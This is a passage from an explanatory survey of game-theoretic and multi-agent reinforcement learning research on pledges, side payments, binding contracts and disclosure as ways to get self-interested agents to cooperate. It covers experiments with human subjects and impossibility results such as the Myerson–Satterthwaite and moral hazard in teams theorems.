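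One solution is to let the players vote after making their pledges. If anyone votes to cancel, all the pledges are void and the players play the original game. Suppose both players expect the row player to pledge 6 if both play B, which would give the row player 4 and the column player 3. They approve that pledge and play B, but cancel after any other pledge and play A. The row player can't gain by offering less, because it would then get 0 instead of 4. With such a vote, players can reach any division of the maximum social welfare that makes everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But Geffner and colleagues consider the vote unrealistic in most settings, because it lets any player cancel contracts that were supposed to bind the others.

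They therefore propose a procedure in which pledges stay binding but players can make only small ones at a time:

1. Each player pledges payments for as many outcomes as it likes, up to a fixed cap for each outcome. It may also promise to destroy some of its own payoff.
2. All players see the pledges, which are added to those from earlier rounds.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. Another round takes place only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they play the game with all the pledges made so far.

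In the example the cap is 1. The row player pledges 1 more in each round, to be paid if both play B, and the payoffs from both playing B change as follows:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Column player** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After the sixth round they stop and play B, so they get 4 and 3 instead of the 0 each they started with. The row player might prefer to stop after one round, when it would get 9 if both played B. But if it stops early or pledges something unexpected, the column player plays A, and the row player's best reply is also A, which gives it 0. This penalty is credible because both playing A remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who switches away from A alone loses 2, and pledges capped at 1 are too small to offset that loss in a single round. A pledge of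 20, like the one in Chicken, could remove this equilibrium, and the penalty with it, before anyone could react.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is non-degenerate, roughly, if each player strictly prefers the actions it uses to those it doesn't, and small changes in the payoffs would move the equilibrium only slightly. For any division of the maximum social welfare that gives every player strictly more than such an equilibrium does, there is a cap greater than zero at which the staged procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division. Since the final payoffs add up to the maximum, the players destroy nothing in the outcome they reach. Their promises to destroy payoff change their incentives elsewhere.

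The exceptions are games where the original equilibrium is so fragile that even a tiny pledge can remove it. Geffner and colleagues give this one:

| | Column player plays A | Column player plays B | Column player plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player plays A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player plays B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Row player plays C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

When both play A, neither loses anything by switching to B. The row player can exploit this in the first round by pledging a small payment to the column player if the column player alone switches to B, and promising to destroy a small amount of its own payoff if both play A. Whatever the column player pledges in that round, B becomes a dominant strategy for one of them, and both playing B is the only equilibrium left. The row player then ends the pledging and gets 9, while the column player gets 2 instead of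 its original 5. They never reach the best outcome, in which both play C and get 12 in total. If each player got 5.5 instead of 5 when both play A, a cap below 0.25 would prevent this.

Most equilibria are not so fragile, but the procedure could still be slow. It needs more rounds when there are more players, more actions or larger payoffs, and when the cap is smaller. The theorem guarantees that a small enough cap exists but does not give its size, so anyone running the procedure would have to work it out for each game.

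Even when a good equilibrium exists, agents may fail to reach it. In the example above, both players ending the pledging immediately and playing A is also an equilibrium. Since the theorem covers every division that makes both better off, the row player may hold out for 6 of the 7 while the column player holds out for 5. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division, such as an equal split of the gain, and give explicit instructions for the pledges so that agents don't have to discover them. They also argue that a bad result can't be much worse than the original equilibrium, because anyone can stop after the first small round. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees convergence, and they rely partly on evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests are aligned. A shared default could be easier to arrange among software agents than among people, but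 the agents' owners would still have to agree on it.

### Allowing only payments for the other player's cooperation

A simpler remedy is to restrict what players can promise. In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed a "compensation mechanism". Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it lets each player offer to pay the other for cooperating. Both players see the offers before choosing their actions. A player can't make its offer depend on its own action, which rules out the trick that undermined the matching pledges in the contribution game.

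Charness and colleagues set out the conditions under which a pair of payments can lead to mutual cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this restricted game. In Jackson and Wilkie's contribution game, the only pair that meets these conditions is a payment of 2 from each player, which fails when players can pledge whatever they like. The mechanism doesn't work in every Prisoner's Dilemma. One condition is that both players must do at least as well, after payments are made and received, as they would under mutual defection, and this can be impossible when their payoffs are very different.

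In Qin's example, payments must exceed 6 and 7 to make cooperation dominant for both players. Equilibrium payments never exceed these amounts, because a payer offering more could always reduce its offer slightly and still be certain of the other's cooperation. Self-interested players will therefore offer enough to make mutual cooperation possible, but not enough to guarantee it.

Someone also has to enforce the restriction. In the contribution game, each player would gain from a more complex pledge if the other kept to the simple one, so players who can write any contract have a reason to abandon the mechanism. Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to emerge in such cases, including limits on the contracts players may write. For software agents, a payment platform could accept only offers that depend on the recipient's action. The agents would still choose and fund the payments themselves,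 but they would rely on a shared rule that no single agent could bypass.

### How people behave when they can pay each other

Economists have tested the compensation mechanism on human subjects. In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999), subjects could offer, before playing, to pay each other for cooperating. One player's payoffs were T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, and the other's were 11, 7, 4 and 0. In theory, the first player should offer 4 and the second 3, or 5 and 4 if offers must be whole numbers. The option to make payments raised the cooperation rate from 26% to 50%. Andreoni and Varian called the support for the mechanism encouraging, though they found some evidence that subjects' tastes for cooperation and equity affected their choices.

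Charness and colleagues chose harder games, in which mutual defection remains a second equilibrium even with the payments that theory predicts. They ran nine sessions of 16 participants each at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recruiting mainly students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science. Participants played 25 rounds, each with a partner drawn at random from a group of four. For each of the three games, two sessions allowed payments and one did not. The last column of the table gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, counting only rounds where the offers were consistent with an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

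| | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments | Both cooperate, given suitable offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% | 54% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% | 60% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% | 29% |

The increases are large, and all three are statistically significant. Participants were also fairly good at choosing payments. About 68% of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the game that followed. The larger problem was that participants often failed to cooperate even when the offers were suitable, especially in Game 3, where the joint payoff is only 20 higher under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, compared with 40 higher in the other two games.

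The size of the offers mattered more than the theory predicts. Minimal offers, which only just cover what the recipient would gain by defecting against a cooperator, led to less cooperation than more generous ones, by 18 to 38 percentage points depending on the game. They give the recipient no positive reason to cooperate. In Game 1, for example, if each player offers 12 and the second player cooperates, the first player gets 40 whether it cooperates or defects, but its cooperation is worth 32 to the second. Charness and colleagues compare minimal offers to an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. In both cases, the recipient can punish a selfish partner without losing anything.

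Mutual cooperation was also most common when both players offered the same amount, and least common when the payments widened the gap between their final payoffs. Participants seemed to care about equality mainly when it benefited them, since payments that narrowed the gap made a player more likely to cooperate only if that player gained from them. Equal offers may have worked partly because they are an obvious point to agree on, which would also be a reason to use a default division in the staged procedure.

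In both experiments, players could pay only for the other player's cooperation. The results are good evidence that people can use this restricted mechanism, but they don't show whether people would discover the more manipulative pledges that Jackson and Wilkie describe, or how often people would use them.

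## What do agreed, binding contracts add?

Jackson and Wilkie showed how a player can use a pledge to change the game in its own favor. A contract needs the consent of the affected agents, so they can refuse one that would leave them worse off. Once they agree, the contract can also require them to pay, while a pledge commits only the pledger's own money.

### When acceptance depends on the offer

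The right to refuse is not enough by itself. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) analyses players who simultaneously make binding announcements of what they will pay for each combination of actions and which combinations they will accept payment for. Its example is the contribution game from the previous section.

Suppose both players are to contribute and end with 2 each. The row player could get 4 by not contributing, so it must have pledged at least 2 to the column player in that case, and the column player must have agreed to accept the money. The row player can now cut this pledge to 1.5 and refuse all payments to itself:

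| | Column player contributes | Column player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row player does not** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Not contributing is now dominant for the row player. The column player still contributes, because it gets 0.5 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, and the row player ends with 2.5. The column player's right to refuse did not protect it, because it had to decide what to accept before it knew the size of the pledge.

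Yamada then lets acceptance depend on the promises themselves. In the same game, each player can promise to hand over 2 if it fails to contribute while the other contributes, and can agree to accept only this promise. A player who stops contributing then gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is no more than it gets by contributing. If the row player promises less, the column player refuses, and the row player ends with 0 or 1, depending on whether it still accepts the column player's promise. Yamada proves that, with two players, such rules can support any division of the maximum social welfare that gives each player at least what it gets in some pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) of the original game.

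For larger groups he adds a condition that no payment takes effect unless everyone accepts all of them. In the three-player public goods game, each player could promise to pay 0.25 to each of the others if it is the only one to keep its money. A lone free-rider would then get 1.5 instead of 2, the same as it would get by contributing. If anyone changes its promise or rejects another player's, all the payments are cancelled and the players go back to contributing nothing, which gives them 1 each.

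These promises are also affordable. Jackson and Wilkie's favourable results for three or more players rely on promises of very large sums, which a real agent may not have. Yamada shows that his agreements still work if no player can promise more than it earns from the game in the outcome where the payment is due, provided that no player's final payoff is negative. The free-rider above would owe 0.5 of the 2 it earns.

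Yamada's agreements still have two weaknesses. First, the rule for accepting must also be binding, since a column player who was offered 1.5 and could reconsider would take it rather than get nothing. Second, he proves only that a good equilibrium exists. Failure to agree is also an equilibrium, because if every player refuses everything, no single player can bring about an agreement by changing its own announcement.

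### One agent proposes and the others answer

The second weakness disappears if the agents move in turn. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, add a stage of negotiation to a Markov game, the general model of an environment in which several agents act, receive rewards and move from state to state. One agent proposes a contract, the others accept or refuse, and then all of them play. If they accept, agent i's reward in state s, when the agents take the joint action a, becomes

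r′ᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), with Σᵢ θᵢ(s, a) = 0.

The contract θ lists a transfer for every agent, state and joint action. A negative transfer means the agent pays. The transfers sum to zero, so the contract is budget-balanced. If the agents refuse the contract, they play the original game.

Haupt and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this extended game is socially optimal if the agents can fully observe the state and the set of possible contracts is rich enough. This result is much stronger than Yamada's because it rules out bad equilibria.

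The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows why it holds. Suppose the row player proposes that whoever defects pays the other 2, and that the column player also pays a fee of 0.9 whatever happens. If the column player accepts, the payoffs are:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2.9, 1.1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| **Row player defects** | 1.9, 1.1 | 1.9, 0.1 |

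If the column player accepts, cooperating is dominant for both players, and it can expect a payoff of 1.1. If it refuses, both defect and it gets 1, so it accepts. The row player could raise the fee towards 1, but no further. The row player ends up with almost 3 out of a total of 4. With a pledge alone, the most it could get is just under 2 out of a total of 3.

In general, a proposer can use penalties to make any course of play an equilibrium and fees to collect what the others gain from it. The others will accept as long as they get at least what they would have had without a contract. The most that proposer i can obtain is therefore

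W* − Σⱼ Vⱼ⁰, summed over all the other agents j,

where W* is the maximum social welfare and Vⱼ⁰ is what agent j expects if the contract fails. The proposer can't change the second term, so it does best by making the total as large as possible. A contract that wasted some welfare would waste the proposer's own money. With several responders, the same reasoning works if they answer one after another, since the last to answer then decides alone. If they all answered at once and a single refusal were enough, two of them might both refuse, because neither could rescue the contract by itself.

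### Who gets the gain?

The formula also explains why the proposer gets nearly all of the gain. In the contribution game, where both players expect 0 without an agreement, the proposer could end up with almost 4 and the other player with almost nothing.

Being able to refuse a contract protects the responder from being made worse off. In the game from Geffner and colleagues with payoffs of 10 and −3, a pledge left the column player with −2. Under a contract, the row player must pay the column player at least 3, because the column player can get 0 by refusing.

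When the original game has several equilibria, how the agents divide the total payoff depends on which equilibrium they expect after a refusal. In the asymmetric version of Chicken, the best outcome has a total payoff of 3. A row player who proposes can keep only 1 if a refusal leads to the equilibrium in which the column player gets 2, but can keep all 3 if it leads to the one in which the column player gets 0. The total is the same in both cases, so the theorem still holds, but the agents have good reason to fight over which equilibrium would follow a refusal.

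Agents also have reason to fight over who proposes the contract. Haupt and colleagues give an example in which the result fails when several agents can make proposals. This could happen if a contract took effect only when two agents named the same one. Each could then hold out for terms that favoured itself, and neither could gain by proposing alone. In *CoopEval*, each language model designs a contract and the models then choose one by approval voting, which at least gives no model a permanent right to propose.

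People often resist very unequal offers, as Charness and colleagues found with minimal payments. Software agents that only maximise reward would accept them, though their owners might not keep using an agent that did. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal, the party that sets the terms, offers the same simple linear contract to different learning agents to make the results fairer while maintaining social welfare. This may well be useful, but it needs a principal who cares about fairness, and a self-interested proposer has no reason to.

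### How agents learn to use contracts

The theorem assumes that agents can already predict what will happen under each contract. Learning agents have to find this out by trial and error, and early results can mislead them. Suppose one agent in Cleanup proposes that the others pay it for each patch of waste it removes. Until it learns to clean well and they learn to collect the extra apples, the contract produces little besides payments. The paying agents may learn to refuse it, and then no one gets any more practice under it. A richer set of contracts makes this worse because the agents have more of them to try.

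Haupt and colleagues address the problem with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. It borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to pursue many objectives and is told which one applies. Each contract changes what earns reward, so it can be treated as a separate objective. The agents first practise under contracts drawn at random, whether or not they would have agreed to them, and each agent's policy takes the current contract as an input. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept. By that stage, a contract's value reflects how the agents play once they have learned to respond to it.

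Haupt and colleagues tested binding contracts in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource. *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (Christoffersen, 2024), a thesis on the same framework, reports that contracting raised social welfare both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in more complex simulations such as pollution management. Christoffersen leaves larger problems with more agents to future work.

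In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) later ran MOCA's published code on the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. It settled on mutual defection after only a few iterations, as did ordinary independent learners. Zhu and colleagues say that without a specific choice of contract space and hand-crafted rules, MOCA failed to find a contract that all agents would accept. The result deserves some caution because they were testing a competitor to their own method, but their explanation is plausible. A contract that fines defectors can be described by one number, whereas a general contract for this game needs a separate transfer for each of the four outcomes, and most of those contracts are useless or harmful to somebody.

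The theorem requires a rich set of contracts, and Haupt and colleagues also prove that richer sets lead to higher welfare even when agents can't observe everything. In practice, however, learners may need a small set that someone has chosen because it contains good contracts, and making that choice solves part of the dilemma for them.

### Binding actions instead of payments

Zhu and colleagues avoid payments, partly because changing the agents' rewards may not be feasible. At each step of their game, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions; otherwise, every agent chooses freely.

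The agents' learning method, differentiable commitment learning, also changes how they learn from one another. Each agent calculates how a change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and adjusts the proposal accordingly. It can use the others' actual policies or estimate them from their behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation with either approach, although learning fluctuated more with estimates. Without an agreement, the agents still learned to defect.

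The method also worked in a 16-step grid game, where each step towards the other player's starting point adds 1 to an agent's reward and subtracts 2 from the other's. MOCA and the other methods that Zhu and colleagues compared did not learn to cooperate in this game. In public goods games with 2, 3, 5 and 10 players and a multiplier of 1.5, more than 99% of joint proposals ended in agreement. An agent trained this way refuses to cooperate with a partner who always proposes to defect, so it should do no worse than an ordinary defector against such a partner. For many other methods, there is less evidence about what happens when other agents do not adopt them.

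However, training for the public goods results included an extra penalty for proposals that would make any player worse off than having no agreement. Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't sacrifice self-interest, because agents can still reject proposals that don't benefit them. An owner might still prefer an agent trained without it, especially if other agents sometimes accept bad terms by mistake.

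Another example from the same study shows what payments can add. Two players each choose between two actions. If they choose the same action, each gets 0. Otherwise, one gets 2 and the other gets −1. Without payments, no commitment for a single round can benefit both players, so Zhu and colleagues had to let their agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. A payment of 1.5 from the winner to the loser would give each player 0.5 in a single round. Taking turns also requires that the players meet again, and it wouldn't help in games where the same player always loses, such as the one with payoffs of 10 and −3.

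### Trading actions and shares of reward

Agents can also agree on payments through a market, without negotiating a whole contract beforehand. *Stochastic Market Games* (2022) describes two kinds of market. In an action market, an agent offers to buy a particular action from another agent, which sells the action by taking it. In a shareholder market, agents trade shares in their rewards.

An action market needs less trust than a contract, because the seller delivers the action in the same step. But the buyer has to make the right offer at the right time, and may not learn that a purchase was worthwhile if the benefit arrives late, as it does in Cleanup.

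The offers also give each agent many more options to explore. If agents could trade with everyone at once, the number of options would grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Stochastic Market Games* limits each agent to one buying offer at a time, which leaves

|A| + (N − 1) × |A| × |A|

options at each step, where |A| is the number of ordinary actions and N is the number of agents. With five actions and five agents, that comes to 105 options instead of 5. With ten agents it is 230.

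Shareholder markets add fewer options, since an offer doesn't have to specify an action. But a small trade may have no effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players must each give away more than a third of their rewards before cooperation becomes dominant, so a learner that tries a smaller exchange first will see no change in the other's incentives. A contract can avoid this by setting the whole exchange at once.

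### When a contract can't cover every case

The theorem's requirement of a rich set of contracts is also a strong assumption outside the laboratory, because complex contracts leave things out. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart consider such gaps inevitable in long-term contracts between buyers and sellers. They suggest writing widely accepted norms, such as fair-mindedness, into the contract as guiding principles. This relies on most people already being inclined to follow such norms, which a self-interested agent may not be.

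Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, examine what is lost when contracts are incomplete. They divide the possible states of the world into cells. A contract's terms can depend on the cell but not on which state within it has occurred. This does no harm if the same actions are best throughout the cell. In Cleanup, though, a contract might set a wage for time spent at the river but be unable to vary it with the amount of waste there. It would then offer the same wage whether the river needed several cleaners or none.

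For a contract or other mechanism M, Huang and colleagues measure the loss as

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)],

where ω is the state, W*(ω) is the highest social welfare possible in that state, and W(M, ω) is the welfare of the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under M. They prove that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every available mechanism if contracts are "strictly incontractible". This means that, under every mechanism, there are states with positive probability in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium.

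The theorem follows almost directly from that condition, because agents must lose welfare in any state where the best outcome is not an equilibrium. It is harder to say how often real contracts are this coarse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not apply when contracts are complete, or when they allow unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome. They regard complete contracts as unrealistic.

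Huang and colleagues propose building agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times social welfare, with λ greater than zero. As the first section discussed, owners may not want such agents. Huang and colleagues also note that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is some way to certify which agents are which. The loss they identify is a reason to expect contracts to be less than fully efficient, but a contract that does not cover every state can still be much better than none.

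### Who makes the contract binding?

In the model of Haupt and colleagues, agents can't break a contract. Once they accept it, the transfers become part of their rewards. A critic could object that this assumes away the hardest part of the problem. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma could freely bind themselves, they wouldn't need payments, because they could agree to cooperate.

Commitment devices hold agents to their stated plans, and Zhu and colleagues trace several steps in research on how much binding is necessary. In 2009, Ludovic Renou studied players who could each rule out some of their own actions before playing. This can help in some games but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who commits to cooperate only makes defection safer for the other. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues allowed commitments that depend on the other player's commitment. If each player commits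 to cooperate only if the other does the same, mutual cooperation becomes a stable equilibrium. But each commitment refers to the other, which can create an infinite regress, and the players have to reveal their commitments. In a 2023 version by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, the players reveal their programs' source code. Zhu and colleagues think this disclosure may be impractical, and competing companies would probably think so too.

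Their own procedure avoids the circularity by having agents vote on a public plan. It still needs enforcement, because the environment must carry out the plan once everyone has committed. This research therefore makes commitments easier to state and learn, but someone or something must still enforce them.

A better reply to the objection is that payments may be easier to enforce than actions. Binding an agent's actions requires some control over the agent, while binding a payment only requires control of enough of its money, which could be held in escrow before play begins. The agent can then still defect, but it loses the deposit. Yamada's budget result is encouraging because the sums don't always have to be larger than what is at stake in the game. Christoffersen describes formal contracting as software infrastructure that lets agents commit in advance, which could serve agents with different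 owners and designs.

This reply works only if money matters to the agents. A simulation can add a transfer directly to an agent's reward, but outside a simulation the payment has to be worth something to the recipient. *CoopEval* notes that transfers of value are often not viable, for example when an object's owner is emotionally attached to it and nobody else would value it as much. The enforcer also has to know when a payment is due, so a deposit is no use against a defection that nobody can detect.

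## What if actions or costs are hidden?

Agents must know who cooperated in order to pay for cooperation, and they need some idea of what it costs and what it is worth in order to agree on a price. The theorem that contracts lead to the best outcome assumes that agents can fully observe the state of their environment, and Coase assumed that both parties knew all the relevant facts. Economists have proved two limits on voluntary payments, one for when actions are hidden and one for when costs and benefits are hidden.

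### When nobody can see who did the work

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams whose members can observe their joint output but not one another's effort. Suppose two agents each choose an effort level e, output is the sum of their efforts, and effort costs an agent e²/2. The marginal benefit of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is e, so the efficient level is 1 for each agent. Output is then 2 and the total cost is 1, so social welfare is 1.

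If the agents split the output equally, each receives only half of what its effort adds, so it limits its effort to 0.5. Output falls to 1, total costs are 0.25, and welfare is 0.75. Larger teams fall further short of the maximum. With ten agents and equal shares, each agent's effort is 0.1, and welfare is only 19% of the maximum.

No other way of dividing the output solves the problem. Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a proof, which works as follows in this example. Suppose both agents exert an effort of 1. If one cuts back to 0.9, its effort cost falls by 0.095 and output falls from 2 to 1.9. To deter this, the rule must reduce that agent's pay by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9. But nobody can see which agent cut back, so the rule must reduce both agents' pay by at least that much. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19, but there is only 0.1 less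 to divide. Fines don't help, because a fine on one agent goes to the other, who could then profit by cutting back itself.

An outside party removes this constraint, because pay can then fall by more than output does. Suppose each agent gets 1 if output reaches 2, and the outsider takes everything if it doesn't. An agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095 and loses 1, so both agents exerting an effort of 1 is an equilibrium, and the outsider receives nothing. Holmstrom concludes that the principal of a firm has a role in running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget. He suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

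However, this outsider profits when the team narrowly misses its target. It could offer one agent slightly more than 0.905 to cut back to 0.9, and keep the rest of the output, which is almost 1. The agents might instead agree to destroy any output below the target, much as players in Geffner and colleagues' staged procedure promise to destroy payoff. But as the online notes *Holmstrom (1999)* point out, the agents would renegotiate instead of carrying out this threat, since both would rather share 1.9 than destroy it. Software that the agents couldn't amend might make the threat credible, although it would also destroy output after an honest mistake.

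The theorem has exceptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that a budget-balanced contract can sometimes achieve efficient effort by punishing all but one agent when output is low. This works only if the agents dislike risk, so it wouldn't deter software that maximises its expected reward.

Better evidence is a more promising route for software agents, whose logs might record much more than total output. *Joint Production in Teams* considers n agents, where agent i controls aᵢ separate kinds of effort and the team can observe m measures of output. In almost all such cases, an efficient budget-balanced scheme exists exactly when

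m > (a₁ + … + aₙ)/(n − 1).

Two agents with one kind of effort each need at least three measures, while three or more such agents need only two. With enough measures, any shortfall that one agent could cause has a pattern that at least one other agent could not have produced, so that other agent can receive the fines. *How to share it out* (2017) finds that a simple contract based on rank can also lead team members to share information honestly and work efficiently in a wide range of situations.

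### When costs and benefits are private

Agents may see what everyone does but not know what it costs them. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses the example of professional cycling, where riders know more about their own fitness than their teammates do. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had supported an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish himself was strong.

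*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) analyses the simplest case, a sale between two people. The agent that could cooperate is like a seller with a private cost c, and the agent that would benefit is like a buyer with a private value v. Cooperation is worthwhile when v exceeds c.

Suppose c and v are independent, each can fall anywhere within its own interval, and the two intervals overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a deal exactly when one is worthwhile, if neither side expects to lose by taking part and no outsider adds money. The theorem covers every set of bargaining rules because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both sides report their true figures.

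In the main example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.2 and the value is 0.8, the ask is 0.38 and the bid is 0.62, so they trade at 0.5. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the ask is 0.52 and the bid is 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2.

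Deals go through only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, and no other procedure produces a higher expected gain. About 44% (7/16) of the worthwhile deals therefore fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the agents lose only about 16% (5/32) of the possible gains.

Each side exaggerates because its own figure affects the price. A procedure that removed this temptation and still completed every worthwhile deal would have to give each side, on average, the whole gain from the deal. Together the two sides would receive twice what the deal produces, so an outsider would have to contribute an average of 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain. The team had a similar problem, because each of its two agents had to bear the full loss from a shortfall.

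The losses can be larger with other distributions, but *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains. In the worst cases, it captures no more than half. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) reaches the same fraction for a broader class of markets. But the best procedure can be complicated, and it requires knowing exactly how likely each cost and value is.

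A fixed price is much simpler, and neither side has a reason to lie because lying can't change the price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a well-chosen fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains when the median cost is below the median value. In the example above, a fixed price of 0.5 captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the best procedure. This seems a small loss for agents that have to make many deals quickly.

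A middleman can make things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls all trade in this example maximises its profit by allowing only deals with a gain of at least 1/2. Only a quarter of the worthwhile deals then happen, and they yield half of the possible gains. A payment platform in a similar position would have the same incentive.

The theorem also has exceptions. If the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile deal. The theorem assumes that each side's payoff rises in direct proportion to its money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops this assumption and finds natural examples in which efficient trade is possible.

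Honest agents don't necessarily solve the problem either. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, studied a bargaining game in which the seller's cost is 10 or 70 and the buyer's value is 30 or 90. If both sides bargain strategically, there is an equilibrium in which every worthwhile deal goes through. If some traders always state their true figures, that equilibrium disappears, because the others are tempted to hold out for a better price from an honest partner. In the experiment, adding honest computer traders did not lower efficiency, but human subjects failed to reach full efficiency with or without them. Talking face to face beforehand helped, though some subjects still misrepresented their figures and lost worthwhile deals.

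### Can agents reveal what they know?

People usually can't prove what something is worth to them, but a software agent might be able to by letting another agent inspect its code or its owner's instructions. If proof is free and everyone knows it is available, private information can unravel, with every seller's cost becoming known. A seller with the highest possible cost proves it to get a sufficient price. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has a lower cost, so the seller with the next-highest cost has a reason to prove its cost too, and so on until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the lowest cost.

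Disclosure can hurt the agent that discloses, though. In the deal at 0.5 above, the seller with a cost of 0.2 gained 0.3. If the buyer knew the cost and could make a final offer, it would offer barely more than 0.2. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in such situations, an agent that can prove its information can be worse off in some equilibria than if it couldn't.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which an agent refuses to disclose information even though this leads to war. One country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong. Suppose that a strong army would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and that fighting costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value. If the first country thinks the other's army is unlikely to be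 strong, it offers 0.2 of the territory. A weak country accepts, but a strong one expects 0.6 from fighting and rejects the offer.

Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, which would raise the offer to 0.6. But they would also find a weak point that the first country could attack, so the strong country refuses to admit them. An earlier version of the work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, compares this to an AI agent that can prove one fact only by sharing its entire source code or neural network. If the country could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough.

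DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. The strong country lets the inspectors in only if the first country binds itself not to attack the weak point and to offer, say, 0.7. The first country then keeps 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would expect from a war.

They prove that agents can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium under these conditions:

- Agents can prove their private information and can't prove anything false.
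- Each agent can bind both its actions and its disclosures to depend on the other agents' commitments.
- The agents share a source of randomness that they all trust.
- Each agent, given what it knows about itself, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own information from it.

In the bargaining example, each side could commit to prove its figure and trade at the midpoint if the other side has made the same commitment, and to refuse any deal otherwise. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, they would trade at 0.5 and gain 0.1 each. Every other worthwhile deal would also go through. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns information that agents can misreport.

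A commitment that works only between exact copies of the same program would be of little use between agents from different companies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates the other agents' programs to check whether they would disclose and cooperate. Since those programs may also be simulating it, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which stops the simulations from continuing forever. Other agents can exploit this, but they gain at most u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], where u is the highest payoff in the game. When ε is 1%, this limit is about 2% of u.

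DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an idealised standard and say that today's AI systems lack the transparency and commitment abilities it requires. Sharing code may also reveal information that an agent meant to disclose only under certain conditions. To prevent this, they suggest keeping private data in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Developers may also need to coordinate so that one company's agent can understand another's commitments.

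*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that agents transparent enough to predict each other's play in a one-time game could often use that transparency to reveal commitments instead. This may be true of some agents, but verifying that an agent is bound by a commitment is harder than predicting what it will probably do.

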